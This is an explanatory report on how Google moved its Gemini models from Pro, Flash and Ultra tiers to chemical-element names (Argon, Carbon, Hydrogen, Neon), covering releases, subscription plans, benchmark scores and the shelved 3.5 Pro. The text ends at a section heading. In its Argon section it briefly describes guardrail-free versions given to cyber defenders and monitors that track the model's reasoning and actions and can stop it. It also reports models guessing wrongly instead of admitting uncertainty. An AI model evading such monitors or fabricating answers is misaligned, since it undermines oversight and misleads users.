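# Google's change from Pro and Flash to chemical-element names for its Gemini 4 models

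## What Pro, Flash and Ultra meant before Gemini 4

Gemini is Google's family of AI models, which produce the answers in its chatbot and in part of its search engine. Older Gemini models mostly had names ending in Pro, Flash or Flash-Lite, but in autumn 2026 Google named the first four Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. According to *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026), Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, Carbon on 10 November, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November.

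Buyers could at least guess what Pro, Flash and Ultra meant. Their guesses were not always right, partly because the meanings shifted over three years and partly because Google also used Pro and Ultra as subscription names.

### The parts of a name

Before Gemini 4, a model's name gave its generation number and then its tier, or class within that generation. Pro models were the stronger ones, Flash models were faster and cheaper, and Flash-Lite models were the cheapest. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a Pro model of the third generation, and the figure after the point marked an update within that generation. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was a later release from the same generation. In a July 2026 list for developers, Google recommended 3.1 Pro for complex problem-solving and coding. In a later copy of the list, Google described 3.5 Flash-Lite as its fastest and most cost-effective 3.5 model, suited to large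 volumes of work.

A higher number meant a newer model, but Google did not update all its tiers at once. By October 2026 its list included both Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nobody could tell from the names alone which was better, because Flash had the higher number but Pro was the higher tier.

### From three sizes to Flash-Lite

The tier names originally referred to model size. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023 in three sizes. Ultra was the largest and most capable, for highly complex tasks. Pro, the middle size, was the best model "for scaling across a wide range of tasks". Nano was the most efficient and small enough to run on a phone. Google added Pro to its chatbot, then called Bard, the same day, but had to complete safety checks before releasing Ultra.

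Ultra reached the public two months later. *Bard becomes Gemini* (Hsiao, 2024) announced that the chatbot would take the name of the models and that a paid version, Gemini Advanced, would give access to "Ultra 1.0" (Google sometimes put the tier word first at the time). Gemini Advanced came with the Google One AI Premium plan, which cost $19.99 a month. For a short while, the best subscription gave access to the best tier, Ultra, while people who did not pay got Pro. The word Pro now refers to something people pay for.

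It did not last, because Google never released a second Ultra, and Pro became the top tier by default. The next generation, 1.5, began with a Pro model, and by May 2024 Google was adding 1.5 Pro to Gemini Advanced. Google's release log for developers, which runs from December 2023 to October 2026, lists Imagen 4 Ultra, an image generator, but no Gemini Ultra of any generation.

Google introduced Flash on 14 May 2024 because some applications needed faster responses and a lower cost than 1.5 Pro could offer (Hassabis, 2024, *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*). Google made 1.5 Flash by distillation, which transfers the most essential knowledge and skills of a larger model, in this case 1.5 Pro, to a smaller one. Hassabis recommended it for summaries, chat, captions and extracting data from long documents. Google described Flash as a lighter model than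 Pro, and it was the fastest model the company offered developers.

Google measures and prices the use of its models in tokens, pieces of text that are often parts of words. ITPro's *Google shows off new smaller generative AI tools and an AI agent* puts a token at about four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. Developers pay one price for input tokens (what they send) and a higher one for output tokens (what the model writes back). *Updated production-ready Gemini models*, a post on the software developer Willison's weblog, recorded a cut in the price of 1.5 Pro from $3.50 to $1.25 per million input tokens for shorter prompts, from 1 October 2024. The corresponding price for 1.5 Flash was $0.075, according to Willison (2025) in *Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite*. Even after the cut, Pro cost about seventeen times as much as Flash per input token.

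Even with a gap that wide, Google needed a tier below Flash because Flash itself was becoming a more ambitious model. Google had already released a smaller version, 1.5 Flash-8B, in October 2024, and in February 2025 it gave the bottom of the range its own name with Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Google (2025) explained that developers liked the price and speed of 1.5 Flash, and that the new model kept both while improving the quality. It said the model could write one-line captions for around 40,000 photos for less than a dollar. In Willison's figures, 2.0 Flash-Lite cost the same as 1.5 Flash, at $0.075 per million input tokens.

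So the cheapest tier of the second generation had the same price as the previous generation's middle tier, and in Google's own tests it beat that older model on most benchmarks. The cheapest tier's price then changed too. Kilpatrick and Gleicher (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is now stable and generally available*, listed the next version, still the cheapest model in its family, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. A tier name ranked a model against others of roughly the same age and did not stand for a fixed level of ability or a fixed price.

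9to5Google's *Google explains how ‘Gemini’ got its name* quotes Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, on an early proposal at Google to name the models after stars, because stars come in quite a few different sizes. Like the element names, these names would have come from nature, but Google could have arranged them in order of size.

### Plans, and the places where people meet the models

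A plan is a subscription that a consumer buys from Google. The paid plans are AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra, and free use can be counted as a fourth plan. Writers who cover the plans, and sometimes Google itself, also call them "tiers", which is confusing.

Most of the plan names date from 2025. On 20 May, Ben-Yair (2025), in *Introducing Google AI Ultra*, announced a new top plan at $249.99 a month and renamed the existing AI Premium plan Google AI Pro. The renamed plan still cost $19.99, and the "Gemini Advanced" label disappeared, as 9to5Google's *Google announces ‘AI Pro’ and new $250/month ‘Ultra’ subscription* (2025) noted. AI Plus, the cheapest paid plan, started in Indonesia. Google extended it to 40 more countries that September, according to Shah's *Google AI Plus — our newest AI plan — is now available* (2025), and to the United States in January 2026 at $8 a month, according to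 Android Authority's *Google's best AI plan comes to the US for just $8* (2026). Prices and rights have since changed, but each plan is still a bundle. The first AI Ultra subscribers also got 30 terabytes of storage and YouTube without advertisements, so Ultra described the whole package rather than any one model in it.

A plan governs how much a person can use Gemini in several places, including the Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity. The Gemini app is the chatbot, on the web and on phones, and it has a menu of models. AI Mode is the conversational part of Google Search. Antigravity is Google's coding tool, in which models work as agents, writing, testing and running code over many steps without a person directing each one. In the app's menu, Google has added short descriptions to the model names. 9to5Google's *Gemini app moves 2.5 Flash and Pro into 'preview'* (2025) reproduces the menu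 of May 2025, where "Fast all-around help" stood next to 2.0 Flash and "Reasoning, math & code" next to 2.5 Pro.

Developers mostly use the Gemini API, an interface that lets their programs call the models. Google charges for it by use, separately from the four consumer plans. A program selects a model by sending its model ID, an exact string, rather than by picking from a menu. The first ID, in December 2023, was gemini-pro, with no generation number. Later IDs followed the public names closely. For example, gemini-3.5-flash-lite is Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and gemini-4-argon is Gemini 4 Argon.

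The ID for Gemini 3.1 Pro, gemini-3.1-pro-preview, marks it as a preview, a release that Google may change or withdraw at short notice. A release in general availability, which Google also calls stable, usually does not change. Developers may build working products on a preview, but Google sets tighter limits on how often they can call it and promises only two weeks' warning before retiring it. In practice the warning can be shorter. According to its release log, Google gave notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview on 26 February 2026 and shut it down eleven days later, on 9 March, after which the old ID led to 3.1 Pro.

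A thinking level is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers. Constantin reports that Gemini 4 Neon has four levels (low, medium, high and xhigh), with high as the default. Google used to indicate reasoning in the model's name. In early 2025, the app's menu listed 2.0 Flash Thinking Experimental as if it were a separate product. By that summer, developers could switch reasoning on or off in 2.5 Flash-Lite.

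### One word for a model and a plan

Google's subscription page, *Get more out of Gemini*, shows how the names of its models and plans overlapped. In late October 2026 it offered free users "our Flash-Lite model" and AI Plus subscribers "our Flash model". AI Pro subscribers could use Gemini 4 Argon, "our Pro model" and "our Flash model". "I have Gemini Pro" could therefore refer to the plan or the model, and someone on the Pro plan might be using Flash. The page used "our Pro model" and "the Pro plan" within a couple of lines of each other. It also gave free users limited access to Nano Banana Pro, an image generator, so not everything with Pro in its name required the Pro plan. The small print on cancellation still referred to a "Google One AI Premium subscription", a name Google had retired seventeen months earlier.

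The name Ultra was arguably more confusing than Pro, which referred to both a plan and a model. AI Ultra subscribers got the highest limits on Argon, Pro and Flash, but they had no Ultra model to use, and there had been no current one when the plan went on sale. Ben-Yair promised the first subscribers Deep Think, a reasoning mode, in 2.5 Pro. Google's help page likewise lists the "Gemini 3 Pro model" in AI Mode among the plan's benefits. Subscribers who remembered February 2024, when the best subscription did include Ultra, could reasonably have expected an Ultra model. Google may use the name for a model again. In December 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported, in *Google Gemini 4新模型代號曝光！命名來自元素週期表；傳籌備Ultra旗艦模型* (2026), that "Ultra" was among several unannounced names in leaked Gemini 4 code and test information.

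Reviewers had been complaining about the names for some time. Two days after the plans were renamed, Johnson (2025), in *Google’s AI product names are confusing as hell*, called the company's naming conventions "diabolical". Johnson's article describes AI Pro as the former Gemini Advanced, which is slightly wrong, since Gemini Advanced was the paid chatbot included in the AI Premium plan. The mistake shows how easy the names were to confuse. Hicks, Snyder and colleagues (2024), in *Google Gemini AI*, a guide that Android Central keeps updated, warn that Gemini has so many versions and features "that it's hard to keep track", though they complain more about the number of names than the overlap between them.

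The irritation of a few journalists is weak evidence about subscribers in general, but Google's own conduct is somewhat better evidence. By May 2026 it was selling two plans called AI Ultra, one with five times the usage of AI Pro and the other with twenty times. Google kept the same name for both, though Android Authority reported that month that it was redesigning its website to make the difference clear.

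## The last Pro and Flash models and the arrival of Argon, February to October 2026

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released on 19 February 2026, was the last Pro model before Gemini 4. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), a short document on the model's design and limits, describes it as Google's most advanced model for complex tasks. It came three months after Gemini 3 Pro, so customers had some reason to expect another Pro model by the summer. Google instead spent the next six months updating the cheaper tiers.

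The table lists the main models that Google released under the old names in 2026, except those for images, audio and robots. The dates come from Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list of when the company published or last updated each card. Other sources give the same dates for the releases of 3.1 Pro, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash.

| Date in 2026 | Pro | Flash | Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 February | 3.1 Pro | | |
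| 3 March | | | 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| 19 May | | 3.5 Flash | |
| 21 July | | 3.6 Flash | 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| 13 August | | 3.7 Flash | |
| 2 September | | 3.8 Flash | |

### Flash overtakes Pro

Google introduced 3.5 Flash at I/O, its annual developer conference. *Gemini 3.5*, the launch post, claimed "frontier performance for agents and coding". Google made the model available immediately to everyone in the Gemini app and AI Mode, and to developers through Antigravity and the Gemini API. In July, Google was still recommending 3.1 Pro for coding, among other tasks, so the two tiers had begun to overlap.

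The next three Flash models were smaller steps. Google built 3.6 Flash on 3.5 Flash and called it "our workhorse model", one that needed fewer tokens for its work, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026). Google updated its cheapest tier the same day but numbered that model 3.5. Three weeks later it released 3.7 Flash at half the original per-token price of 3.6 Flash, according to Google's *The latest AI news we announced in August 2026* (2026). Google released 3.8 Flash, which it had based on 3.7 Flash, after three more weeks, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026).

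By then Flash was arguably the better tier. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reported that 3.8 Flash was Google's best model on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely watched ranking of AI models, ahead of every Pro model but only tenth overall. On DeepSWE, which tests whether a model can turn a short request into a working change to existing software, 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of runs. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 did about as well but cost $11.84 per task, against $2.36 for Flash.

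Part of the improvement came from the model doing more work per task. Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash, at a high thinking level, produced about 30% more output tokens per task than 3.7 Flash and took more steps. The price per token had not changed, but the average task cost about 40% more.

Google had practical reasons to concentrate on Flash. Shao, citing a Wall Street Journal report, explains that a Flash model takes less computing capacity to modify than a Pro model, so several research teams can try different approaches at the same time. Google also said it was short of computing capacity. Its models were processing about 22 billion tokens a minute for developers' and businesses' programs in the second quarter, up from 16 billion the quarter before. Google credited 3.8 Flash's progress partly to long-running AI agents that repeatedly evaluated and refined the Gemini models. Shao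 thinks this method might be easier to apply to small models than to large ones, but that is hard to check from outside Google.

### What happened to Gemini 3.5 Pro

When Google launched 3.5 Flash in May, it said that it was "hard at work on 3.5 Pro", and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, gave June as the release date. Google did not release 3.5 Pro that month.

In mid-July, Bloomberg reported that the model's weakness in coding was partly responsible for the delay (Southern, 2026, *Gemini 3.5 Pro Delayed Over Coding, Bloomberg Reports*). According to Li's 9to5Google article, *Gemini 3.5 Pro delays due to coding performance*, Bloomberg also reported that Google had changed Gemini's training data in late June to improve its coding, with disappointing results. Li infers that Google had more or less restarted development after the conference. Google gave the press no new date and did not hint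 at a cancellation, saying that it was "currently testing 3.5 Pro, an upgraded Flash model, and other models with partners". The upgraded Flash model was presumably 3.6 Flash, which came out within days.

The model did appear briefly that month. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026), a user posted a screenshot of 3.5 Pro on Arena, a public site for comparing AI models. The user had time for only one drawing test before the model disappeared, about half an hour after it appeared.

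The first tentative reports that Google had given up on 3.5 Pro came in August. 凤凰网's article, dated 11 August, relays a report in which the research firm SemiAnalysis said that Google might have shelved the model internally and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. Two days later, when 3.7 Flash came out, Google declined to discuss the fate of 3.5 Pro with reporters, according to Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026). Google had already said that it was training Gemini 4 and was excited by the early results. Axios thought it possible that Google would scrap 3.5 Pro and make "Gemini 4 Pro" its next large model, but no model of that name appeared.

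The Wall Street Journal gave the most informative explanation. According to Shao's summary, Google had produced candidates for 3.5 Pro and discarded them because they did not improve enough on Flash. This fits Bloomberg's account, since the Flash models were improving at coding just as 3.5 Pro was struggling with it. It also suggests that the old names had become a constraint, because customers expected the more expensive Pro model to be clearly stronger than the current Flash model, and each new Flash release made that harder to achieve. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Google has not confirmed either.

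Google seems never to have announced that it cancelled 3.5 Pro. Its website still described the model as "coming soon" on 3 September. As of 30 September, the company's list of current and retiring models for developers did not include it, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards still had no card for it in November. It is reasonable to call the model cancelled, but this is an inference from its absence.

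Meanwhile, in *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user asked whether the model would ever come out. Another replied that it would probably be in the next two weeks, and a third doubted that Google could release anything that did not compete with the best models from other companies.

### The complaint about 3.1 Pro

For some businesses the missing model was a practical problem. *Gemini 4 Argon is for cyber defenders only* (Tuffin, 2026) describes a mid-September discussion on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers, in which a developer with the username waldrews asked whether Google had killed "its enterprise workhorse model". The developer's company was using Gemini to process millions of cases, each with hundreds of thousands of tokens of documents (a thousand pages is about 300,000 tokens). At that volume the company needed a model that usually reasoned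 correctly the first time, because repeated checks would multiply the cost.

Waldrews believed that Google would retire Gemini 2.5 Pro in October, before any newer Pro model reached general availability. The obvious replacement, 3.1 Pro, was "bizarrely still not in General Availability status", so the company could not use it for work restricted to the United States. Google's abrupt shutdown of Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March was another reason to be wary of relying on previews.

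The October date may have been a mistake. Tuffin checked the 30 September version of Google's shutdown schedule for the Gemini API and found no end date for 2.5 Pro. Google was promising to keep the model running until further notice, but only for customers who had used it before. Tuffin suggests the developer may have read the schedule for another Google service, such as its business cloud platform, Vertex AI, but could not confirm this.

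The rest of the complaint is mostly accurate. The same page still listed 3.1 Pro as a preview after seven months, and it was the only Pro model available to new customers. Google was recommending 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite for new projects. Businesses that wanted a stable model could move to 3.8 Flash, which had a published price list, but they had no stable successor in the Pro tier.

That mattered more for some work than for others. "Flash is the new Pro, try it first", one commenter advised, and another thought 3.8 Flash at a high thinking level was better than 3.1 Pro. A third, who was moving carefully to the newer Flash models, was mostly satisfied but had found a few tasks on which they did worse. Waldrews accepted that Flash beat the old Pro models on benchmarks and could handle long documents, but did not trust it with complicated rules where errors had serious consequences. When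 another commenter proposed having several agents check each other's work, Waldrews replied that this worked better for interactive software development than for processing many very large inputs.

These are the opinions of a few programmers on one website, and none of them published a test. Still, the names were supposed to show which model was stronger. In 2024, someone choosing between Pro and Flash could assume that Pro was stronger and decide whether it was worth the money. In September 2026, the choice was between an old Pro preview and a new, stable Flash model, and experienced users could not agree on which was stronger.

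### Argon goes to security teams first

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026), Google's chief AI architect, described it as "our frontier model for real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense". "Frontier" is the industry's usual word for the most capable current models. Moon (2026), in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, adds that Google had also trained it to be good at creative writing. Argon was therefore a general-purpose model, although people who read only that day's headlines could easily have thought it was a security product.

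The most concrete change in Argon was a higher output limit, which is separate from the amount of text a model can read. Earlier Gemini models could produce at most 64,000 tokens, or roughly 48,000 words, in one response. Google raised the limit to 1 million tokens. Few people want an answer that long, but a model's reasoning also uses output tokens. Google says the higher limit lets Argon think and write for hundreds of thousands of tokens in a single run (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*).

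Google had already given Argon jobs of that size. Riley (2026) reports in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* that thousands of Google employees were using the model before the announcement. Argon agents rewrote 32,000 lines of a video decoder in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors. The result ran 2.7 times faster than an earlier Rust version and produced identical video. Other agents looked for wasted memory in Google's data centres and freed more than 300 tebibytes. According to Zorz, a larger project to convert more than 800,000 lines at the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system was still going through audits and tests.

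Google reported a score of 77.9% for Argon on DeepSWE, against 74.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's newest Opus model. Argon's score is only about four points above the one Shao gives for 3.8 Flash, though the two figures may come from different test setups. Argon's lead over Opus 5.5 was wider on AutomationBench, a test of complete business tasks, where Argon scored 51.3% and Opus 5.5 scored 42.5%. Riley cites a count by the technology site VentureBeat in which Argon led outright on 12 of the 18 benchmarks in Google's charts. Google chose those benchmarks, but included several that Argon lost.

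At first, only members of the Fairwind Program could use the model outside Google. Google had opened the program on 3 September with a security version of 3.8 Flash. Shao describes Fairwind as a scheme for governments and their cybersecurity authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that maintain widely used software. By the end of the month more than 650 organisations had joined, including the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

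These members got a version of Argon without the guardrails that normally stop models from helping with cyberattacks. Defenders need this because finding a weakness to repair takes much the same work as finding one to exploit. According to Google, Argon could find a serious vulnerability, confirm that it was real and patch it without human help. The security company Wiz was already using it to scan public infrastructure for free. Google said the model had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, in healthcare software that hospitals use worldwide. Google did not name the software or say whether anyone had fixed the flaw, as Zorz points out, so outsiders cannot assess the example.

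Google said it delayed the release to everyone else for safety reasons. Kavukcuoglu wrote that releasing capabilities at this level "requires a phased approach". The company was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, and was adjusting them with feedback from the first testers. It had also set up monitors that followed the model's reasoning and actions and could stop it. Argon was also going through the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. CNN Chile's *Google lanza Gemini 4 Argon*, a report from the news agency EFE, places the launch one day after Pichai and other industry leaders signed a voluntary White House accord on AI that included audits.

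The announcement made no immediate difference to the developers who had been asking for a new Pro model. Tuffin found an early Hacker News comment in which a user asked Google not to switch off its old, generally available Pro model until a new one was also generally available.

### General release on 13 October

Soon afterwards, on 13 October, Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post that Google was giving "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" access to Argon. The web page's title described the model more broadly, as "available for everyone".

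In the Gemini app, "everyone" meant subscribers to the two higher plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra, according to iGuRu.gr's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a Greek report from the following day. Two weeks earlier, Google had said it would begin with AI Ultra subscribers and paying API customers, so AI Pro subscribers may have received access sooner than they expected. Google also changed the app at the same time, letting users switch from chatting to assigning tasks that Gemini would keep working on while they were away from the computer, and adding Antigravity's coding interface to the Mac version.

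### Successor, substitute or neither

Google called Argon "our frontier model" in September and "our latest frontier model" in October, without mentioning a tier. It did not describe Argon as the successor to 3.1 Pro or as a substitute for 3.5 Pro. Zorz, who covered the launch in some detail, mentions neither Pro model. Google presented Argon's new output limit as an advance on older Gemini models in general, and it compared Argon with the security version of 3.8 Flash in a test by Wiz, in which a model probes live websites without seeing their code.

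Argon may have been the replacement for 3.5 Pro, but the evidence for this is its timing. Google had promised a large model for the summer and failed to deliver it, and the next large model it released was Argon. SemiAnalysis and Axios had both predicted in August that Gemini 4 might fill the gap. Google has not said whether Argon grew out of the work on 3.5 Pro or whether it would have released both if the earlier model had turned out better.

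Google's subscription page provides better evidence that Argon did not simply replace 3.1 Pro. In late October, two weeks after the general release, the page offered AI Pro subscribers Argon and "our Pro model" as separate items. Google had apparently added a model above the Pro tier and left 3.1 Pro in place, still as a preview, without saying for how long.

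## Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, and which earlier models they replaced

Argon was Google's strongest model for only four weeks. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, and by 18 November it had also released Hydrogen and Neon. Hydrogen matches the earlier 3.8 Flash fairly well, but Carbon is a poor match for 3.1 Pro. Google kept 3.1 Pro in the Gemini app after Carbon arrived and removed it only when Neon arrived.

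### Carbon, for long and difficult projects

*Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) described Carbon as "our strongest model", with particular strengths in cybersecurity and "long horizon" work, in which an agent must take many steps before it produces a result. Google had given Argon much the same role a month earlier. The full title of the new post called Carbon "our next frontier model".

The release also followed Argon's pattern. At first Google let only some cybersecurity defenders use Carbon, according to HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Carbon」を発表。現在は一部のサイバー防御担当者向け* (2026). The wider release came on 10 November, 13 days after the announcement, the same interval as for Argon. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) lists the same four groups of users as before, but fewer consumers got access. According to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*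 (Keverenge, 2026), only the most expensive plan included Carbon, whereas Argon had also been available to AI Pro subscribers.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis had access to Carbon before the wider release. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranks Carbon first on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests into one score, with 59 at the high thinking level. Carbon had the best result on four of the tests. It scored nine points more than Argon at almost the same average cost per task ($7.76 against $7.68 at standard prices).

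The gains were uneven. On Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, Carbon scored 59 and came second, behind Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 62. The firm found this notable because Google had historically done badly at coding. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Carbon was well ahead of Argon but behind several competitors, including the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Carbon had a slightly worse "hallucination rate" than Argon, at 11% compared with 4%. Artificial Analysis defines this as the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it does not know. Carbon also answered 58% of all questions correctly, up from 48% for Argon. Out of 100 questions, Argon would get about two wrong and decline to answer 50, while Carbon would get about five wrong. Most people would probably accept more wrong answers in exchange for more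 correct ones. Carbon's hallucination rate was still the second lowest of any model, and Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had rates of 50%.

Artificial Analysis compared Carbon with Argon on nearly every measure. A direct comparison between Carbon and 3.1 Pro is hard to find. The closest substitute is the firm's September test of Argon, which described 3.1 Pro as Google's previous non-Flash model. On the version of the index in use at the time, Argon scored 53 and 3.1 Pro scored 30. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests work at a computer's command line, Argon passed 57% of tasks and 3.1 Pro only about 4%. 3.1 Pro did better only on factual accuracy, by five points. Since Carbon is stronger than Argon, it must be far ahead of 3.1 Pro overall, as is almost everything else Google released that autumn.

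### Hydrogen, for everyday work

Google released Hydrogen on 12 November, two days after it opened Carbon to subscribers. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, called it "our daily driver for agentic workflows", meaning the default model for work given to agents. Gizchina's *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen Launches with Faster AI and Smarter Search* (2026) lists writing, coding, research and work with files among Hydrogen's uses, and contrasts it with Carbon and Argon, which were for problems that needed deeper reasoning.

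Hydrogen had no early-access period for security teams. Anyone could use it from the first day, including people who paid nothing, according to Riley's *Google releases Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a lower-cost model said to outscore Argon* (2026). Google also put it into Search worldwide and called this Search's biggest model upgrade ever, according to すまほん!!'s *Googleが新型高速AI。Flashならぬ「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」発表、誰でも使える！* (2026). The Japanese site calls Hydrogen the newest model in the Flash line and jokes in its headline that the new fast model is not a Flash. Placing Hydrogen in that line was the writer's interpretation, but Google's choice of comparisons supports it.

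Most of those comparisons were with 3.8 Flash. Google reported that Hydrogen finished tasks 2.5 times faster at the default thinking level and made things up less than a fifth as often. On Terminal-Bench 4.1, a newer version of the command-line test, Hydrogen scored 57% and 3.8 Flash 18.2%. Gizchina reported more cautiously that Hydrogen finished "some coding tasks" up to 2.5 times faster, which suggests that the gain varies by task.

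For AI Mode, Google instead showed an answer from 3.5 Flash next to one from Hydrogen. Google had put 3.5 Flash into AI Mode in May, and may have kept it there while updating Flash three times for other uses. If so, people who used AI Mode went straight from 3.5 Flash to Hydrogen, skipping the three models in between.

LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Hydrogen pèche (lui aussi) par gourmandise* (2026), from the French business technology press, considers Hydrogen a worthwhile replacement for 3.8 Flash that comes close to Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, but complains that it uses too many tokens. LeMagIT blames the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, though it found this reasoning easier to read than before. High token use is compatible with Google's claim about speed, since a model that writes more can still finish sooner if it writes fast enough, but it matters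 to anyone who pays by the token. Artificial Analysis had made a similar complaint about 3.8 Flash in September, so Hydrogen may have inherited the problem from the model it replaced.

Hydrogen also introduced a fourth thinking level, xhigh, above the three that Gemini models already had. On the Intelligence Index, Hydrogen scored 51 at high, its default level, and 54 at xhigh. Argon scored 50 at high. A one-point lead is too small to show that Hydrogen was the better model, and an average over many tests can hide large differences on individual tests. Still, six weeks after Google introduced Argon as its frontier model, its new model for everyday work scored about as well.

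The same day, Google added Orchestrator to Antigravity. The feature switches between Carbon and Hydrogen during a session, so that Carbon can plan the work while Hydrogen does the routine coding and testing. In Google's own tests, Orchestrator came close to Carbon's success rate while using 24% less of a subscriber's usage allowance and finishing 19% faster. It did not use Argon, which left Argon's role unclear.

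### Neon, between the two

On 18 November, Google introduced Neon, a model between Hydrogen and Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, presented it as a model for complex coding and analysis at a lower cost. In a passage that Constantin quotes, Kavukcuoglu also recommended it for "complex, high-frequency workflows", meaning difficult work that a business does repeatedly. ケータイ Watch's *グーグル、推論の深さとコスト効率を両立した新AIモデル「Gemini 4 Neon」を発表 APIやGeminiアプリで提供* (2026) similarly describes it as a model for complex software development and for completing business tasks quickly.

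According to Aubard (2026) in *Gemini 4 Neon*, an ordinary subscriber might use Neon to summarise a PDF, go through a spreadsheet, or check information in emails against a shared document. Aubard suggests testing Neon by giving it several files at once and asking for something specific, such as a summary of three documents.

Neon was measured mainly against Carbon. Neon at xhigh scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, one point more than Carbon at high, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Neon averaged about 21 minutes per task and Carbon about 36. Neon wrote about 15% more tokens per task but produced them nearly twice as fast, at around 110 per second against 57. It also cost 17% less per task ($6.44 against $7.76), entirely because Google charges less per token for it.

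Some claims about Neon were more favorable, such as the headline of Constantin's article, which quotes "3x the speed and 60% of the cost", apparently compared with Carbon. The thinking level probably explains some of the difference. Artificial Analysis found that Neon at high was as good as Carbon at high for less than half the cost per task, so 60% falls between its results for the two levels. The claim of triple speed is harder to reconcile with the firm's measurements, at least if it refers to how fast the model generates text.

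More thinking did not always help Neon, either. On GDP.pdf, a test of visual reasoning, it scored 33.4% at the high setting, five points more than Carbon, but 28.0% at xhigh. On AA-Briefcase, Neon scored higher than any other model for presenting its work. With Google's Antigravity software, it scored 59 on the index for coding agents, matching or slightly beating Anthropic's best models at around half the cost or less.

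In Google's internal tests, Neon made up facts less often than any other Gemini 4 model, according to Spider's Web's *Menu w Gemini to był chaos. Google posprzątał i dorzucił mocną nowość* (2026). That would be impressive, since Artificial Analysis had measured a rate of 4% for Argon. But the claim is hard to check, because Google may have used a different test and did not give a rate for Neon in its launch article.

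### The four models on one index

Artificial Analysis changed its Intelligence Index in the middle of these launches, so some of the published scores are misleading to compare. Argon first scored 53 on version 4.3.2 of the index, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* shows. Version 5, with two new tests and three upgraded ones, followed on 27 October, the day before Google announced Carbon. On version 5, Hydrogen scores 51 and Argon 50, although Argon's original score makes it look like the stronger model.

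The table uses version 5 only. The Hydrogen scores and the Argon score beside them are the ones that Google published at Hydrogen's launch.

| Model | Thinking level | Intelligence Index, version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Argon | high | 50 |
| Hydrogen | high | 51 |
| Hydrogen | xhigh | 54 |
| Carbon | high | 60 (59 at launch) |
| Neon | high | about 60 |
| Neon | xhigh | 61 |

Argon and Hydrogen score in the low fifties on this index, while Carbon and Neon score around sixty. Google places Neon below Carbon in its range, but the two score the same at the high thinking level, and Neon leads by one point only with the extra thinking level. The reason to choose Carbon over Neon must therefore be its performance on particular kinds of work, such as the very long projects for which Google recommends it, and the index does not show whether Carbon is better at those.

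Coding index scores from different months also need to be compared with care. Artificial Analysis gave Carbon 59 and Opus 5.5 62 in October, but 55 and 58 by the time Neon launched in November. Both scores fell by four points, so the firm had presumably changed the test. Neon's 59 in November is therefore a better result than Carbon's 59 in October, since Carbon had only 55 by then.

The older models have no version 5 scores here, but the September results allow a rough ranking. Argon was 12 points ahead of 3.8 Flash and 23 ahead of 3.1 Pro, so 3.1 Pro was 11 points behind Flash. Since Hydrogen is about level with Argon, even the lowest of the new models is probably much stronger than the last Pro. If being better were enough, all four Gemini 4 models would count as replacements for 3.1 Pro.

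### What "replaced" can mean

A new model can replace an old one in three senses. It can take the old model's place in the Gemini app's menu. It can also be the model that Google compares with the old one, which at least shows what Google expects customers to be upgrading from. For developers, a replacement is usually the model that Google recommends when it retires another. One of these can easily happen without the others. For example, Google can remove a model from the app while developers' programs go on using it.

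Comparison is the weakest of the three kinds of evidence, because it suggests that one model replaced another only if the older model also lost its role. Google and Artificial Analysis had good reason to compare Neon with Carbon, since Carbon was the strongest Gemini model available, but Carbon stayed in the menu and Google still recommends it for the hardest work.

### The menu before and after 18 November

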